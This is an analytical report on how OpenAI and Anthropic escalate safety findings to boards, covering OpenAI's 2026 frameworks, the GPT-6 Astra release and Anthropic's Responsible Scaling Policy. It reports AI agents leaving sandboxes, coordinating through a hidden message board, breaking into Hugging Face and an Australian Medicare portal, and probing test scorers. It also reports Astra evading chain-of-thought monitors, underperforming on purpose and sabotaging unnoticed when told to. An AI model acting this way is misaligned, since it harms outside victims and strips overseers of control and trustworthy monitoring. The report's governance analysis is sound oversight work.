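In May 2026 OpenAI added another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how the company meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's law on frontier AI and the European code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The two policies overlap but differ in what they cover and how they rank risks, so a director would need to know which one a report was based on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that could help someone cause $2 billion in damage would therefore count under this policy but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. The newer policy also covers harmful manipulation, which is close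 to the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it uses numbered tiers instead of High and Critical.

The newer policy describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams contain the problem and look for its root cause, and OpenAI determines whether it must inform the authorities, for which there are public deadlines. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents, so an AI agent that breaks into a computer network could fall under both. The published summary includes no step for informing the board or its safety committee. The full plan may include such a step, but no deadline for it is public.

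OpenAI allows only certain people and groups to propose changes to this policy: the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the safety committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days. A research team that found a gap in the policy would have to persuade someone on that list to propose a change.

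OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that legally provides the company's most capable models in the European Union, has directors who oversee systemic risk there. A finding about a model may therefore concern both them and Kolter's committee at the foundation. OpenAI hasn't explained what would happen if the two disagreed, for instance if the Irish board thought a model too risky for Europe after the committee had raised no objection. It is also unclear who would brief the Irish directors on a test that a team in San Francisco had run that week.

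The policy makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with the California law and OpenAI Ireland responsible for compliance with the European code, so regulators know which legal entity to contact. Neither the policy nor the Preparedness Framework assigns a risk owner to each research team, such as the team that trains a model to work unattended or the one that adapts it for security work. The framework gives the advisory group and the leader of the safety organisation joint charge of the whole process.

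OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) comes closest to setting a rule for research teams. If automated monitors detect that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good trigger because it sets a deadline and errs towards stopping. But OpenAI doesn't specify which team has to act if the three disagree, or who tells the board afterwards.

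### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

Concerns about GPT-6 Astra tested these rules in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in the unreleased model. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused Astra work that didn't meet the new controls, and promised to let government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

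In the post, OpenAI attributes the conclusion to "we" and does not name the advisory group, the chief executive or the safety committee as having acted. Nor did it name them in its longer post of 18 August, in which it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The advisory group presumably met, perhaps on the fast track, because under the Preparedness Framework it determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

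The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But in 2025 OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and said the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

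Whether OpenAI broke the rule is debatable. It continued some Astra training under the stricter controls and paused the rest. The framework requires OpenAI to specify the new standard but not to publish it, and the company may have specified it internally within days. OpenAI could also argue that the duty began only with a formal designation. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company has, out of caution, treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Outsiders can't check any of these arguments without a published Critical standard, and a director would need to have seen the internal one.

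The designation came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the mixture of evidence behind it. Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. The system card describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during it Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The conclusion rested on a judgment of all this evidence together, which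 is how the framework is meant to work.

In the same post OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The advisory group must apply this test before it makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate then decides. The post again presents the judgement only as something "we believe". OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

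According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme, which can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its launch. Such a review adds an outside check but doesn't replace a decision by the directors, and the White House hasn't published the scheme's rules.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported good news about the model's behaviour and a finding that deserved a director's attention. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. Astra controls this text better than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without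 being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

The company had reasons to go ahead anyway. The evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and in other tests Astra respected security restrictions more often than Sol did. One test was designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Still, monitoring is one of the safeguards that made the release acceptable, and a model that can evade it on request weakens the evidence from every other test. The framework lists undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance only as "research categories", without thresholds of their own. The committee's power to halt a release exists for just this kind of worry. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or his delegate can accept such a residual risk. The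 release announcement doesn't name the person who accepted this one or mention any review by the committee.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing revision

In its next decision, at the end of September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet the company's safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays a CNBC report. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

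The person on record is Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told CNBC that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Under Appendix B, Jain could have made the decision only as the chief executive's delegate. Otherwise she was explaining a decision that Altman or someone else had made. Either way, the outcome counts in the system's favour, because managers held back a flagship product the day before the company's annual developer conference, when the commercial pressure to launch must have been considerable, so the board did not need to overrule them.

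The directors would still need the finding, because a model that stays inside the company can do harm from there, as happened in July when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other teams may also be working with the same training methods. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card addendum for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and links to the launch of another, GPT-6.1 Sol. The teams responsible for those models needed to know what had gone wrong with Astra's successor at least as urgently as the board did.

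The revision of the Preparedness Framework is still outstanding. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. Two weeks later, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. On 29 September the company published new practices for training and said it was still working on a framework to codify them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November includes no new version. Under Appendix B, the advisory group reviews any proposed change and leadership decides on it, so the committee's role in writing the Critical standard may again be limited to seeing it and, if necessary, objecting.

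OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the latest account of the process. It lists GPT-6.1 Astra among models the company is holding back while it needs more time, which sounds more like a postponement than a cancellation. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it is released to the public. This improves on a framework that concentrated on deployment, because it requires a formal decision while only the team that trained the model is working with it. But OpenAI writes that its determinations at these stages "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the safety committee. Under the 2025 framework, every covered deployment goes to the advisory group. If "may" applies only to the new checks during research, the group's role has grown, but if it also applies to releases,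 a compulsory review has become optional.

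## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

A planned release triggers most of OpenAI's rules for escalating safety findings, but in 2026 the company's AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing. The public record is fullest on two cases, the attack on Hugging Face in July and the breach of an Australian government website in June. In both, people inside OpenAI had important information for weeks before it reached everyone who needed it.

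### Warnings in May, June and July

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

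According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the incidents began during training runs in May, when agents discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had used the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, "an internal team" saw an agent using the service for messages and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained whom it told.

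On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was an understandable mistake, because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents behave like hackers, so hacking on the network could look like a test going well. OpenAI has not described any rule in force at the time that would have taken the decision away from the on-call staff.

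The agents' traffic knocked the service offline on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that agents had held administrator-level control of it since 26 June. The security team revoked their credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet with a new message board. They began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July.

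According to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Information seems to have been lost within incident response as well as between the research and security teams.

OpenAI reported the flaw in the service to JFrog, the software's developer, on 6 July. Security teams have an established process for reporting software flaws, and that process worked within a day. Nobody had an equally clear way to report that agents from separate tests were cooperating to get around their restrictions.

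Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed warnings and failed to act on them. The company has admitted much of this. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post from the same day, it wrote that they should have.

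### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They still had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face.

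On 20 July, OpenAI's agents were linked to the attack on Hugging Face. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two because its attacker had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role the following day.

The 19 July alert was about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's network, the company might have learned what had happened from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

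OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the comparison favours the monitor. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the run continued after the June alert even though it reached people who understood roughly what the agents were doing.

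### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

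The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response or the earlier incidents in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. METR gives a start date of 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later.

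Good independent evidence shows what the agents did, but the account of which employees knew what comes almost entirely from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff. Interviewing the team that saw the message board in May would probably clarify more about escalation than reading many more transcripts.

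### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, between the first and second warnings about the message board, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

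Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The Hugging Face incident had prompted that review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

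OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, receives tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident low in impact. The prime minister's office didn't hear until 19 September. Australia was responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI had presented a break-in by an AI agent as a software flaw, and an email like that is likely to end up with technical staff.

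Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, which explains why the email was late. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says people saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, which explains why it went to that inbox. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, so OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it.

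These are the delays in the two cases. The Medicare figures count from 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI's security team knew.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the first sign staff noticed to the break-in | About 46 days | No earlier sign on record |
| From the break-in to OpenAI recognising its own agents | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| From recognition to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
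| From recognition to public disclosure | 1 day | About six weeks |
| From recognition to telling the directors | No published date | No published date |

OpenAI told Hugging Face much faster than it told Australia, but this isn't strong evidence of a good process. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, and OpenAI could hardly have asked about the stolen credentials without revealing something. Services Australia suspected nothing, so the timing was up to OpenAI. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes a similar delay over a German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in the spring. Company officials knew about the hijacking for weeks before it became public.

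### When managers and directors knew

According to the technical report on the Hugging Face incident, response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" after OpenAI had identified the scope of the activity. This suggests that senior management was told on 20 July or soon after, but the report gives no names and no date for the first briefing. For the Medicare incident, the public record shows only that the security team knew by 12 August.

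It is not publicly known when OpenAI's directors learned of either incident. OpenAI ends the technical report by stating that its investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes. It describes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't date any meeting or briefing. A director who followed the news would have known about Hugging Face by 21 July at the latest, and about Medicare by late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public.

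The gap matters most between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face attack and released GPT-6 Astra. The committee could have halted that release. Evidence that another agent had broken into a foreign government's website would have been relevant to whether OpenAI could contain its models, whichever model was responsible. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee had that evidence.

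A director could also have helped without understanding the intrusion. Engineers treated the Medicare breach as a vulnerability to report to other engineers. A director with a background in law or government would quite likely have asked whether anyone had told the Australian government, which no one had done as of mid-August.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking the ExploitGym test from running. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

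The wider pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did so in response to both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary finding about Astra's cyber ability. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses by attacking them. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

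By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links it to the summer's incidents. Both may have contributed, but OpenAI's response time would be less than a week if measured from the 20 September incident and more than a month if measured from the summer's incidents.

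OpenAI announced both pauses as company decisions, and the published accounts do not name anyone who ordered them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, Altman and Brockman later signed a post that describes a pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. They were clearly willing to defend a pause in public, but that doesn't establish who decided on it.

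The missing name matters more for the restarts than for the pauses. If an engineer stops a run unnecessarily, the company loses time and money, but whoever restarts one accepts the risk that the repairs haven't worked. The repairs failed in July, when testing resumed on the 7th and agents were back on the internet the next day. To question a restart, a director would need to know who had approved it and on what evidence.

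### Why release triggers would have missed both

The research model behind the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that few employees used. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so staff could reasonably have concluded that it didn't advance the frontier enough to need a review under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. For internal models, the concern is that they might get around oversight. That concern fits the July events well, but it is much less clear whether a model that OpenAI is only testing counts as "deployed".

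Even if the model had been on its way to release, a release review would have come too late, because it relies on the results of tests such as ExploitGym, and in July the harm happened during the test. OpenAI had also removed safeguards that customers would have had. It estimates that the production version of its software and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems in this test. A reviewer could therefore have correctly found the product safe while the same model still endangered the laboratory.

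A release trigger can sometimes affect training, as it did when OpenAI paused some Astra work in August. This worked because Astra was a future product and people were already gathering evidence about it. A research prototype may never have a release review that would prompt anyone to collect such evidence.

A trigger based on events would have worked better. If OpenAI had required staff to tell a senior safety manager within a day whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, the internal team would have had to report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff would still not have reported the Medicare breach in June, because nobody had noticed it, but OpenAI might have searched its other runs sooner if it had responded seriously to the May report.

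The objection to such a rule is that it would produce a lot of reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and its review goes back to November 2025. If each notification were a separate incident, that would average about two a week. A senior manager can deal with that many, but part-time directors probably shouldn't get an urgent call about each one. They could hear at once about any break-in at another organisation and receive a regular count of the rest, including how many remain unexplained.

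### New rules for incidents and training

OpenAI has since adopted something close to this for its managers. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's intentions, to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The triggers will include attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen before July. The procedure will also set out who can pause a run, notify victims and approve a restart. In the technical report, OpenAI describes these rules as work in progress and lists no step for telling directors.

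Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of that activity. The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. This would help when an engineer is asleep, but the engineers on duty on 27 June were awake and had investigated.

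OpenAI also changed its rules for telling outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework of 16 September under which researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. According to an Australian official's email, which quotes news reports, OpenAI has six business days to publish incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 to publish those that need a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had run from 12 August, the public would have learned of the Medicare breach by 28 August, before Astra's release. OpenAI disclosed six other incidents alongside the framework, but not the Medicare breach. Kwon told the October hearing that the company would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to a more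 recent hack within 48 hours.

OpenAI proposed the most ambitious change on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about the risks of an activity, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and had concluded that frontier training should take place without live internet access.

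The Indian Express reports that the September guidelines include checking training tasks for faults, penalising models that cheat, repeatedly attacking the sandbox to find weaknesses, and keeping agents' records in a form nobody can alter. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. A safety case that followed them should have applied to the May training runs, where the message board began, but might not have applied to the July test.

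OpenAI asks for the documents before "continuing" a run as well as before starting one. This is sensible, because someone writing a safety case in April would probably not have predicted a message board. The case would presumably have said that agents could not reach the internet or communicate with each other, and by 27 June staff had seen them do both. The safety case would have given the on-call responders a written reason to stop the run, and its author would have had to explain why it was safe to start again.

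## Anthropic: a board safety committee and an outside trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sends its risk assessments to its directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and still hold much of the power over it. The company published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it at least eight times.

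### From a test result to a Risk Report

Suppose a team at Anthropic finds that users can bypass the safeguards on questions about biological weapons more easily than the company had thought. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, the finding belongs in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report, and other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers.

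The responsible scaling officer is the employee who runs the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks large contracts against the policy and decides how to interpret its rules. This makes the officer something like a risk owner for the whole company. The policy doesn't assign a risk owner to each research or product team, so if one team retrains another's model, the officer has to notice that the earlier assessment may no longer hold.

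A Risk Report does address one problem of companies with several units, because it has to assess the overall risk as well as each kind of threat, such as weapons or sabotage by an AI system. In the invented company whose five units each stayed just under the reporting limit, someone would have had to add up the risks to write such an assessment. Anthropic also has to report residual risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks its competitors' models are worse, and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

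Findings reach the board mainly through scheduled reports, which can be slow. A report may leave out anything that happened in the 30 days before publication. If the next report comes out six months later, a finding made at the start of those 30 days could go unreported for nearly seven months. The officer could tell the directors sooner, but the policy sets no earlier deadline for an ordinary finding about a model already in use.

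New models can trigger an earlier report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. The 30-day rule covers some models that never go on sale, but only if Anthropic has deployed them internally, so a prototype still in testing, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, might fall outside it.

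### What the directors and trustees receive

After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send it to the board and the trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The feedback may be the most useful part, because it shows directors which objections staff raised and how management dealt with them. But the directors and trustees receive all this after the decision, which ordinarily doesn't need their approval.

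In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its policy to let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The revision also requires regular briefings for them on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy doesn't specify how often these briefings take place or tie them to launches. The trust also advises management on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The separate analysis of a powerful new model is due only when the company releases the model, so trustees could in principle receive it on the same day as the public.

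An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that an outside safety researcher couldn't properly judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, calls this capability condition a very high bar, so for now the trustees' power to ask for a review probably matters more than the compulsory rule.

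Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see the report with only legally necessary cuts, though Anthropic may divide it among several reviewers. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can therefore arrive more than a month after the directors get the report, when customers may already be using the model. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and trust see a report, and may later require it.

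### What staff can see and report

Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal cuts. Until July, everyone with regular clearance could read the full report. Anthropic says it narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information had become too sensitive to circulate so widely. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the newsletter thezvi's reading of its prospectus, so 200 people would be less than 4% of staff.

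Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not work under the responsible scaling officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

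This second route is better than most because the directors hear about complaints that managers have dismissed. It is weakest for complaints about the chief executive, Amodei, who makes release decisions jointly with the officer. A director must be among the recipients of any report about the officer's conduct, but the policy doesn't require this for reports about Amodei, so an employee might have to take such a complaint to one of his subordinates.

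The channel is also limited to breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover an engineer's concern that a test underestimates a model's abilities if the team followed every rule. Since February, employees have been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations, which helps if they're unsure whether a rule applies.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. This review checks whether the company followed its main procedures and doesn't judge the results. The company's own review in 2024 found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The second problem should matter more to a director because it could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

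### When work has to stop

The policy changed most in February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the version of May 2025. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that appears to date from 2025, allowed some delay. If a model needed stronger protections that weren't ready, the company had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were.

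Since February Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It publishes goals for its safety work and grades itself on them, but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It has said it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but says it wants to be ready because it looks likely. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, so directors who accept it need a way to check that it is true and not just convenient.

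The old thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. In February, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. So it wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain finding, because the directors didn't have to wait for agreement on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

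Anthropic still has two commitments to delay work, both for highly capable models. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

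Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has one careless competitor close behind it, because it then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. That seems at least as likely as either of the situations the policy covers. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which leaves the decision with management.

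The threshold for "highly capable" is also demanding. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, models normally improve by a factor of nine in a year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' improvement in one, a factor of 81. Since July, Anthropic has specified that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The hypothetical finding about biological weapons wouldn't trigger either duty to delay unless the model also met this threshold.

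### Who has to approve

The 2025 policy let the chief executive and the officer decide on safeguards and inform the directors, and version 3 keeps that arrangement for ordinary decisions. Before October 2024, Anthropic had planned to give the board the more technical job of approving tests in advance. It dropped the plan because its most accurate tests changed too often.

Version 3 of the policy added one case in which directors have real power. Anthropic may want to go ahead largely because its own models add little to a danger that other companies' models already create, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This rule fits the case of the careless competitor well, because it gives directors and trustees a say when the duties to delay no longer apply.

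It is hard to decide what counts as a major role. The responsible scaling officer interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive approve the reports, so the people whose decision would need approval are also the first to judge whether it does. A director could object after reading the report, but would have little reason to object if it mentioned competitors only in passing. It would be safer if any director or trustee could require a vote.

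The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. The trustees can't veto a revision, even one that reduces their own role in the process.

### The board and its safety committee

Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and began trading publicly on 19 November. The board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to the description of the filing in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. The members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House.

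Neither member is an Anthropic executive, so the committee avoids the problem OpenAI had in 2024, when its chief executive sat on the committee reviewing his work. Narasimhan also knows an industry where companies can't sell a product until a regulator has examined the evidence. But he has a large company to run, and neither man made his career in AI safety, so they will depend heavily on whoever explains the tests to them.

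Under the July version of the policy, which doesn't mention the committee, Risk Reports go to the whole board. One advantage is that the committee's two directors can't be the only ones to receive a report. But two directors are much easier to reach than seven when a finding is urgent, and the policy has no instruction for staff to call them.

The recipients include the company's leaders. Amodei approves the reports as chief executive and then receives them as a director. His sister Daniela Amodei is the company's president and chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is the lead independent director.

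### The trust and the founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders, for instance when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law permits this balance but gives the public no way to enforce it. Anthropic described the trust as an attempt to fill that gap when it announced it in 2023. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Its five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

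R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) dates the trust's majority on the board to 14 April, when Narasimhan joined. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) shows that the majority was gone by 7 October, when the trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but its fourth seat was empty. Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investor held the other three seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. If the board had split three to three over a release he favoured, he would have won. These rules applied before Anthropic adopted a new charter for its stock market listing.

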